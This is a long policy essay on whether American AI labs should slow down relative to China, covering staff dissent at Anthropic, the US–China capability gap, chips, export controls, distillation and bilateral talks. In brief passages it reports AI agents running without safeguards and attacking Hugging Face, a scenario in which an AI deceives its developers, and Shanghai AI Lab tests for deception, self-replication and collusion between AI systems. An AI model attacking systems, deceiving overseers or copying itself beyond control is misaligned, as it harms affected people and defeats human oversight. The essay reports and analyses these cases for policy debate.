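The companies' best defence is that somebody else, such as China or OpenAI, would build superintelligence anyway. This excuses a company only for the risk that would exist without it. Suppose that any lab racing to superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic dropped out and an equally careful rival took its place, the world would be no safer. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone else hurry, and this raises the risk from 10% to 15%, Anthropic is responsible for the extra five percentage points, even though its rivals would have raced without it.

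Several colleagues who were still at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026). Samuel Marks echoed Coxon's account, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called it "broadly accurate". If Hubinger is right that there is no plan, building superintelligence before China would bring little benefit, because the winner wouldn't control it.

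Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counters the suspicion that warnings about AI are advertisements for it, but doesn't show that his judgement of the risk is correct. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, said on the podcast ChinaTalk that he wasn't very surprised that a thousand copies of a persistent model had behaved strangely at Hugging Face, given a hard task and no safeguards, but he thought human extinction was "a very, very big jump" from there.

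### Yao's objection to "adversarial nation"

Yao Shunyu, a theoretical physicist who trained at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude. He resigned on 19 September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. Tech Buzz China (2026) distinguishes him from another well-known AI researcher of the same name, who now works at Tencent.

Yao (2025) wrote in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that about 40% of his reason for leaving Anthropic was that he strongly disagreed with its "anti-china statements". He mentioned a recent announcement that had called China an "adversarial nation". He believed that most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description too, but he didn't see a way to stay. The other 60% involved internal information that he couldn't share, so news reports that he left over China give only part of his reason.

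Yao doesn't say what policy he would prefer, and someone could share his objection and still support chip controls. In his essays, Amodei usually directs his warnings at the Chinese Communist Party. The phrase "adversarial nation" is broader, and a Chinese researcher could reasonably hear it as a description of the country where his family lives. Anthropic could drop the phrase without changing any of its policies.

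The company also has a practical reason to do so. American labs employ many researchers from China, and a lead in AI depends on keeping them. An anonymous former OpenAI employee said some technical staff there from China and other countries were also uneasy about OpenAI's language, according to Global Times, citing the *South China Morning Post*. Yao moved to Google DeepMind, which is owned by an American company, so the United States did not lose him. Google DeepMind's leaders had also said that democracies should lead in AI, which suggests Yao could tolerate a company that wanted to stay ahead of China as long as it didn't call China an enemy.

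### Former employees on how to deal with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on controlling superintelligence at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that argued for racing harder. He expected AGI by about 2027 and thought a lead of even a few months might then decide which country dominated. He wanted the labs to protect their secrets much better from Chinese spies, and the US government to take charge of a national AGI project.

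Aschenbrenner also wanted an eventual deal with China. He proposed that once Beijing could see it was going to lose, Washington would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He didn't think an earlier treaty would work, because a government that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by developing it first. The agreements between Trump and Xi this autumn don't refute his argument, since they set up a channel and a dialogue but don't limit what either country may build.

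This is close to Amodei's order of events, and Aschenbrenner would also use some of the lead for safety. But he would have waited to do so until AI was about to automate its own development, while Amodei thinks that point has arrived and wants to start slowing down.

Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after about four years, mostly working on safety, called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" when he announced his departure. He pointed out that a lab that wants to be responsible still has to worry about others cutting corners to catch up. He has since argued that the United States and China each need ways to contain dangerous AI and to check that the other is doing the same. The case for this is that finishing first doesn't stop the country in second place from building its own superintelligence a few months later, and if that one escapes control, it endangers the winner too. Aschenbrenner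 would answer that the winner could dictate terms by then. That might be true, but the winner would first need to control its own AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which American researchers find signs that their AI is deceiving them, but a Chinese project close behind gives their leaders a reason to continue. It is a story and can't prove anything, but it clearly describes how a race could lead sensible people to ignore a warning. Mowshowitz reports that after *Pacing the Frontier* came out, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chances that the world would choose a safer path.

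Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024, has focused on institutions. Like Hassabis, he has outlined a "CERN for AI", and he now runs an organisation that promotes independent audits of frontier labs. Any treaty on AI would need people who know how to do such audits.

### How many employees share these views

The letter is the best available evidence of what staff think, and it isn't very good evidence. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces:

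| Company | Share who had signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

More than 90% of Anthropic's employees hadn't signed, but some may not have seen the letter yet, and others may have agreed with it but disliked petitions. The larger share of signers at Anthropic doesn't necessarily mean its staff are more worried, since signing is easier when the chief executive has signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the list probably reflects research leaders' views better than everyone else's.

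Resignations are even harder to generalise from. Fortune counts Coxon's as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, but people who stay because they are content don't usually announce it. Yao's belief that most of his colleagues disliked the phrase "adversarial nation" is one person's impression.

A survey avoids some of these problems. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, and about 38% chose a faster one. But most respondents didn't work at frontier labs, and they answered long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The question also wasn't about China. To learn whether lab staff side with Moore or with Thiessen, a pollster would have to ask them whether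 American labs should slow down if Chinese labs refuse to.

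## How far behind China is, and what keeps it there

The best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Chinese labs' shortage of chips alone should put them about a year behind, but they seem to make up roughly half of that gap by learning from American models and methods. If so, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than people who warn about losing the race usually assume.

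### Why the estimates differ

Some widely quoted figures for the gap are differences in test scores. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard had narrowed to 2.7%, from 17% in 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, from The Next Web, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6%, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. These figures are hard to convert into the time China would need to catch up, because two models can score almost the same on easy questions when one is much better at hard ones.

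For deciding whether to slow down, a lead in months is more useful, but its length depends on which models one compares. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index, has scores for 2025 that give two quite different answers:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed that in July, four months later.
- OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April. DeepSeek's V3.2 still fell short of that in December, more than seven months later.

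The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for the Qwen model is about three points either way. The best American score rose by roughly a point a month that year, so measurement error could change the estimated gap by about three months, a large part of the total.

Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, because American labs often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so a Chinese lab that looks seven months behind may be almost a year behind what an American lab already has. A ChinaTalk analysis from December 2026 adds about two months to the American lead for this reason.

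Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba sells some of its strongest only as a service. People tend to treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing, and a comparison limited to open models leaves those Alibaba models out.

Finally, some estimates cover a single field. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Cyber skills depend heavily on coding, where ChinaTalk thinks China is closest and has copied most. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, used a wider set of tests and found V4 Pro about eight months behind.

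| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on one index, by release date | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models on a suite of tests | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 2026 | Open Chinese models and closed frontier models, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
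| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | A synthesis, based mainly on Epoch's average | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 without fast-following |

A narrow estimate can still be the right one to use. For someone worried about Chinese hackers, the gap in cyber capabilities matters more than an average that includes mathematics and general knowledge.

The gap may have grown this autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that set Chinese models back somewhat, so part of the apparent growth comes from the new tests. Tom's Hardware also speculates that the gap between open and frontier models, which Mozilla put at three to six months in September, could reach nine months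 if American efforts to stop distillation succeed.

### The chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper. Epoch measures total computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6% given Epoch's uncertainty.

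The Council on Foreign Relations also estimates 4% for 2026, but it makes more generous assumptions about Huawei's production. It expects the share to fall to 2% in 2027, even as Huawei doubles its output from two million chips to four million. If Huawei's chips stay about as powerful as they are now, this implies that Nvidia's output of computing power will roughly quadruple in a year. The 2% estimate will be too low if Nvidia's next generation of chips is late.

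Huawei's most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the part of the chip that does the calculations. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory chips, and Chinese firms can't yet make much of it. According to Epoch, only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower substitute, and most of the rest will depend on smuggled supplies and a stockpile of Samsung memory, which Epoch expects to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's entire usable supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

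Epoch expects that by then Chinese memory production will have grown and the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking circuits vertically, but not before 2030.

These comparisons use performance on paper, which probably overstates how well Huawei's chips work in practice because its software is less mature. Huawei does less badly on price. Epoch guesses that Huawei's newest chip will cost about half as much as Nvidia's B300, which would make the two about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a model can respond to users, so Huawei's chips may be reasonable value for running models even though they are poor for training them. That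 gives some support to Altman's remark that China could build inference capacity quickly, but Huawei would first need enough memory for the chips.

### The chips China gets from abroad

Chinese labs have much more computing power than Huawei could supply. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much to use. American chips account for most of the difference and should provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

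The sixteenfold advantage could shrink even if China got no more chips, because Chinese companies divide their computing power among themselves. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, imagined Beijing pooling most of that power in a national project with 10% of the world's AI computing power. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much. The group assumed the pooling would start in 2026, which looks too early now that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are still competing with one another, but an alarmed Chinese government could pool their computing power later.

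Renting servers abroad is Chinese companies' biggest source of restricted computing power. After the US tightened its chip export rules in October 2023, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet might have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

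The November rule is meant to end this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips, so the rule would cover a project of that size. It also covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips already installed in a data centre, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, but this exemption could be difficult to police because a company can use the same chips for recommendations and for training.

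Smuggling looks small by comparison, at least in the cases that investigators have found. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, or some 4,000 chips at about $40,000 for a top chip. A much larger failure happened in Taiwan, where TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei after a Chinese proxy company placed the order, according to Heim in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. Together, the dies provided about as much computing power as a million H100s.

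Amodei may therefore be right that smugglers couldn't hide $100 billion in trade, but Chinese companies haven't needed smuggling on that scale. Renting chips seemed to be legal, and so was buying gaming and design graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Chinese companies acquired more than one million of these cards for AI this year.

Licensed chip sales to China have nearly stopped, partly because of Beijing. In January the US began considering applications to sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. But the Chinese government restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as many calculations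 as an H100, so these chips have roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, but didn't explain why.

### How much Chinese labs gain by copying

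The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most careful estimate of how much distillation helps. According to ChinaTalk, the researchers start from America's sixteenfold advantage in computing power. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, they calculate that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. They then use results from distillation experiments to estimate that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

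According to 80,000 Hours, copying helps Chinese labs about as much as having four times as many chips would. A factor of sixteen in computing power is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same number of months, each is worth a little over three, and half of the lead is two doublings, or a factor of four.

Distillation can plausibly do this because American labs now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. Chinese labs can train on the finished solutions without spending computing power on the failed attempts. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a study in which 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's best model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. A small model has more to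 learn from a stronger one than a model already near the frontier does, so the study doesn't show how much distillation helped Kimi K3.

Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from Claude in five months, mostly through Alibaba's campaign, which concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. This amount of copying shows that the labs thought the data was worth having, but not how much it improved their models. According to *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026), Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks people exaggerate how much of the grey market for Claude accounts is used for copying. Some of the customers are students and professors who just want to use a good model.

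Another possible explanation for the missing six months is that Chinese labs use their chips more efficiently. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, and Chan also gives Chinese innovations some credit. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much of the difference, because labs with more chips can run more experiments and can adopt the Chinese ideas once they are published. This is a good reason to expect American labs to be at least as efficient overall. But Chinese labs, which have more to gain from saving chips, could still be ahead in the particular methods that do so.

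ChinaTalk thinks copying in the broad sense is worth slightly more than 6.5 months. It prefers to call this "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind a leader. A lab that waits can buy last season's training data at a fraction of the price and avoid methods that others have shown don't work. It may also benefit from theft or gossip. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a smaller estimate in the Hindustan Times article, saying a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a much larger one, describing a Chinese plan to use smuggled chips and stolen advances to keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. In all three estimates, China would be further behind on its own.

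None of this helps China take the lead. Epoch AI lists three ways for a lab with few chips to catch up: find better methods faster than its rivals, copy their methods, or train on the output of their models, which is called distillation. Only the first could put it in front. Some Chinese founders worry about this. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he reportedly told them that copying Claude would at best let them keep closing the gap. Another report says he banned it to avoid trouble with the White House.

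American labs are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a customer who uses Claude to write software still sees the code and the steps it took, and a Chinese lab can train on those without the hidden reasoning. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. If the safeguards hold, the gap should grow over the next few Chinese releases. If they hold and the gap doesn't grow, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic thinks.

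### Whether the export controls work

The export controls have clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. Huawei has trouble with memory and with SMIC's machines because of what the US and its allies refuse to sell. It is harder to show whether the controls have also held back Chinese models, because the labs got so many American chips by other routes.

The November rule should close one of those routes, but it is too early to see the result. According to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5. They also said Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, rather than six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027.

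The rule probably hasn't caused Z.ai's delay so far. It took effect only on 19 November, and some data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). One of the Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation, and said the rule could cause another. Kyle Chan told VOA he would expect the effects in that order. Blocking distillation hurts the later stages of training, which labs repeat for each minor release, while losing rented chips hurts the long first stage that a new flagship needs.

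The evidence from inside Chinese companies is mixed. The person who described Moonshot's plans said that data centres in China couldn't make up for what it would lose abroad. A former ByteDance researcher said that some labs distilled from Claude because they lacked chips and good data. But according to Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages*, Tencent's president has told investors that the company has "ample high-end chips" for several more rounds of training, partly because its software uses them better. He had a reason to reassure investors, and Tencent also has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, so its supply may depend on the sort of arrangement that Washington is now restricting. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on chips abroad, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to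 use its chips instead. The rule could therefore hurt some Chinese labs badly and barely affect others.

Altman doubted in 2025 that export controls would work, because he thought China would find workarounds or build its own chip factories. He was right about the workarounds, but enforcement can close them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. He looks less right about the factories, at least for this decade. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

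Critics also say the controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who can't buy from Nvidia. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to make the whole supply chain self-reliant, and Tom's Hardware cites a projection that domestic firms will supply about half of China's high-end AI chips this year. The controls must have strengthened that incentive. But Beijing has kept 600,000 legal H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it seems to want self-reliance even when American chips are available, and dropping the controls wouldn't change that.

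Controls therefore only delay China, but delay is what Amodei wants from them. Three or four years of weaker Chinese chips matter a lot if the most dangerous period comes before 2030, but if it comes in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up sales and influence only to face a stronger competitor.

Even when export controls work, they are less likely to stop a Chinese lab from training one very good model than to stop China from running millions of copies of it. Heim compares chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make many. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, and by Epoch's figures they didn't. His main point still matters, because comparing only each side's best model understates the American advantage in how much AI each country can use.

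### What a slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States might slow AI. Companies could keep building new models but wait longer to release them, or they could limit development itself, for instance by using less computing power or not letting AI automate the research.

Suppose that every American lab holds its new models back for an extra six months. At the moment, the best released American model is about seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, and on ChinaTalk's estimate the best unreleased model is about nine months ahead. What happens next depends on how much Chinese labs need the released models:

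| Chinese progress depends on American releases | Lead of the best released model | Lead of the best unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |
| By half | 4 months | 12 months |
| Completely | 7 months | 15 months |

If Chinese labs don't need American models, they progress as before while the American models on sale get older, and customers can soon buy a Chinese model that is nearly as good. If Chinese labs depend completely on American models, they lose six months of new material to learn from and fall back as far as the American releases do, so the public gap stays at seven months. ChinaTalk expects something close to this second outcome because it thinks China gains about six months by following the United States.

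The unreleased models' lead doesn't shrink in any of the three cases, because American labs keep developing them. That is reassuring about China, but it also means that the policy, like Hassabis's release tests, wouldn't slow development inside the companies. A delay would also reduce the labs' revenue, so they would buy fewer chips, an effect the table doesn't account for.

Now suppose the labs release models as usual but use only half as much computing power to develop them. Their sixteenfold advantage becomes eightfold, and at a little over three months per doubling, the lead that computing power should produce falls from 13 months to about 10. If copying still removes half of that lead, the actual gap shrinks from about six and a half months to five. If copying still removes the full 6.5 months, the gap shrinks to a little over three. The first assumption is more plausible, because a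 follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions of this kind would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

Chip controls could restore the ratio to sixteen to one if they halved the computing power of Chinese labs at the same time.

A permanent cap would reduce the American lead much more than a one-off cut. If American labs' computing power stayed fixed, each doubling of China's would cut about three more months from the lead their chips should give them. To prevent this, governments would need to raise the cap from time to time, keep chips from China, or persuade Beijing to adopt a cap too.

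The same reasoning changes the earlier example, in which American developers with an eight-month lead work at half speed for a year, Chinese developers keep their usual pace, and the lead falls to two months. If the lead is only eight months because copying has halved an underlying gap of sixteen, the year at half speed reduces the underlying gap to ten months, and copying halves that to an actual lead of five. The United States then loses three months of its lead instead of six.

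The result for delayed releases depends on whether the new safeguards against distillation work. If they do, Chinese labs already get little from American releases, and they would lose little more if those releases were delayed. The public gap would then shrink by most of the six months, but from a starting point closer to 13 months than to seven.

The result for computing power depends on past trends continuing. Doubling it has been worth about three months while people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, extra chips would also provide extra researchers, and a doubling could be worth much more. A cut in American computing power would then shrink the lead by more than these figures show, and losing rented chips would set China back further than they show.

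## Whether China is racing to AGI and would accept limits

The Chinese government doesn't seem to be racing to AGI. Its plans and spending are mostly meant to spread AI through the economy and to make China's own chips, though it also wants to lead the world in AI and to use it in its armed forces. The heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but some of the people developing their models doubt that their companies will build it first. Beijing has dismissed American calls for a slowdown, but the US government doesn't appear to have proposed one to China, so nobody knows whether China would refuse one on equal terms.

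### What Beijing wants from AI

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the race to AGI a misleading story that American technologists and policymakers tell. It says China's strategy serves long-term development, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence.

The best evidence for this is AI Plus, an initiative that China's cabinet, the State Council, launched in August 2025. Its targets are for take-up of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Officials could probably meet both targets with models not much better than today's.

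The opposite reading starts from the government's 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for using AI in military command, war games and weapons. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, told officials to attach importance to AGI while guarding against risks. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the instruction may be less ambitious than it sounds in English. China could also want to lead in AI without believing that a single invention will decide who leads.

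China's spending is better evidence than its plans of whether it is racing to AGI. American private investment in AI is roughly 23 times China's, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That comparison leaves out much of what the Chinese state spends, but state spending also suggests that China is not sprinting to AGI. The national chip fund launched in 2024 has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while the national AI fund launched in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan.

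AGI needs chips too, so a patient government that wanted AGI might spend in the same order. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get, including the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Trump said in May that China had turned down H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University partly blames the American terms. Washington takes a share of the revenue and requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese worry about tampering and backdoors. A government in a desperate hurry might have accepted those terms, so the refusal is still evidence that China isn't rushing to build AGI, though weaker evidence than if the chips had come without conditions.

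China could be dangerous without AGI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Ordinary improvements in AI would help with that. A limit on the most advanced models would therefore not affect much of the military competition, which might make the limit easier for Beijing to accept and less valuable to Washington.

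Beijing could also change its mind. Its present strategy makes sense if AI spreads like electricity and followers can catch up, but much less sense if the first country to automate AI research gains a permanent lead. Amodei has said publicly that this automation has begun, and Chinese officials can read his essays. The longer American companies insist that the next two years are decisive, the more likely someone in Beijing is to believe them.

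### What the heads of the labs want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would arrive in his lifetime. He said money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the ban on shipping advanced chips to China was.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal in AI. That September he called AGI a certainty and described it as a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu, like his American counterparts, benefits when customers believe his claims about AI.

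Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that AGI might threaten people, but that giving it up would mean giving up on raising the limits of human civilisation. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, warned the same audience that the success of Chinese open models did not mean China had overtaken the United States. He thought the gap might even be widening. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at 20% or less. He explained that American labs could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his team needed most of its own to serve customers.

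Tang and Lin spoke six months before Kimi K3, and they may be more confident now. They also had reasons to sound modest, because talk of a widening gap can attract state support and reassure Washington. But Lin's explanation fits what outsiders know about China's chip shortage, and an executive who only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to give himself odds of one in five.

The Chinese companies therefore seem to want what Anthropic and OpenAI want, and to expect to get it later. Their ambitions matter less to an agreement than those of the American labs, because Beijing can overrule them more easily than Washington can overrule the American labs. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Liang and Yang could hardly refuse if the Party ordered them to limit the training of frontier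 models, or to pool their chips and race. What the companies want now is therefore a poor guide to what they would do if the Party came to care about AGI.

### How seriously China takes the dangers

Xi talks about loss of control in much the same terms as Western leaders. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for AI to stay "always under human control" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). But he also compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability" (Tsinghua CISS, *Beyond the AI race*, 2026). Like most governments, China's wants both speed and control, and it hasn't said which it would give up if the two conflicted.

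Chinese policy has become more specific about catastrophic risks. In September 2025 the authorities published a new version of their safety framework, which covers AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself beyond human control. The framework also warns that open models make misuse easier, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reproduced by QOSHE. This warning is notable because China's leading AI companies mostly publish open models. But the framework is only guidance, and the article finds that Beijing still talks about these risks more than it acts on them.

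Some of the best evidence of Chinese work on the problem comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it tested 18 language models, Chinese and foreign, in seven areas:

- attacks on computer systems
- help with biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception
- uncontrolled AI research
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

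The lab set two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The lab couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

American safety researchers would recognise nearly every item on this list, so the two countries' scientists could probably agree on what to test. The exercise is much weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because Shanghai AI Lab isn't a regulator and nothing in the exercise obliged DeepSeek or Alibaba to hold back a model that did badly.

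The Chinese companies' own record looks worse. Anthropic cites a finding that 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs have published safety results, though labs may run tests they don't publish. Chinese law requires companies to assess the security of chatbots they offer to the public, but the authorities have focused mainly on whether the answers are politically acceptable. A lab can therefore run many tests without finding out whether its model would help someone make a pathogen.

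Tests of the finished models suggest that secrecy alone doesn't explain the 3 of 13. In US government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but anyone can download the model and check the result. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, though, so the result is weak evidence of what DeepSeek does now.

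The *Foreign Affairs* article offers a more hopeful precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and brought many of its biosafety ethics rules close to Western ones, at least on paper. This shows Beijing can impose limits quickly after a scandal. But China gave up little by banning gene-edited babies, because no other country was racing to produce them.

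The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, thinks the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care about AI risk, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. It adds that Beijing probably worries more about a rushed American model than about its own labs, which it believes it can control. The attack on Hugging Face would have strengthened that view, since OpenAI's agents carried it out. If the think tank is right, Beijing has good reason to want limits on American labs and to hear about their accidents, but it may not see why its own labs need limits too.

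### The talks since May

The *Foreign Affairs* article says the 2024 Geneva talks failed because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent diplomats who cared more about foreign policy and chip controls.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Bessent, who leads the American side, said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", according to Fudan University. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists, criminals and other "non-state actors". This was an easy place to begin, because both governments would be restraining other people. He also wanted to put American values into AI and "roll those out to the world", which is unlikely to have encouraged the Chinese to see the talks as neutral.

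Washington's requests remained modest as the September talks approached. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported that the Americans had suggested labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Trump was just as dismissive after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage, and told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would "stop our progress". Forlini (2026) gives this account in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*.

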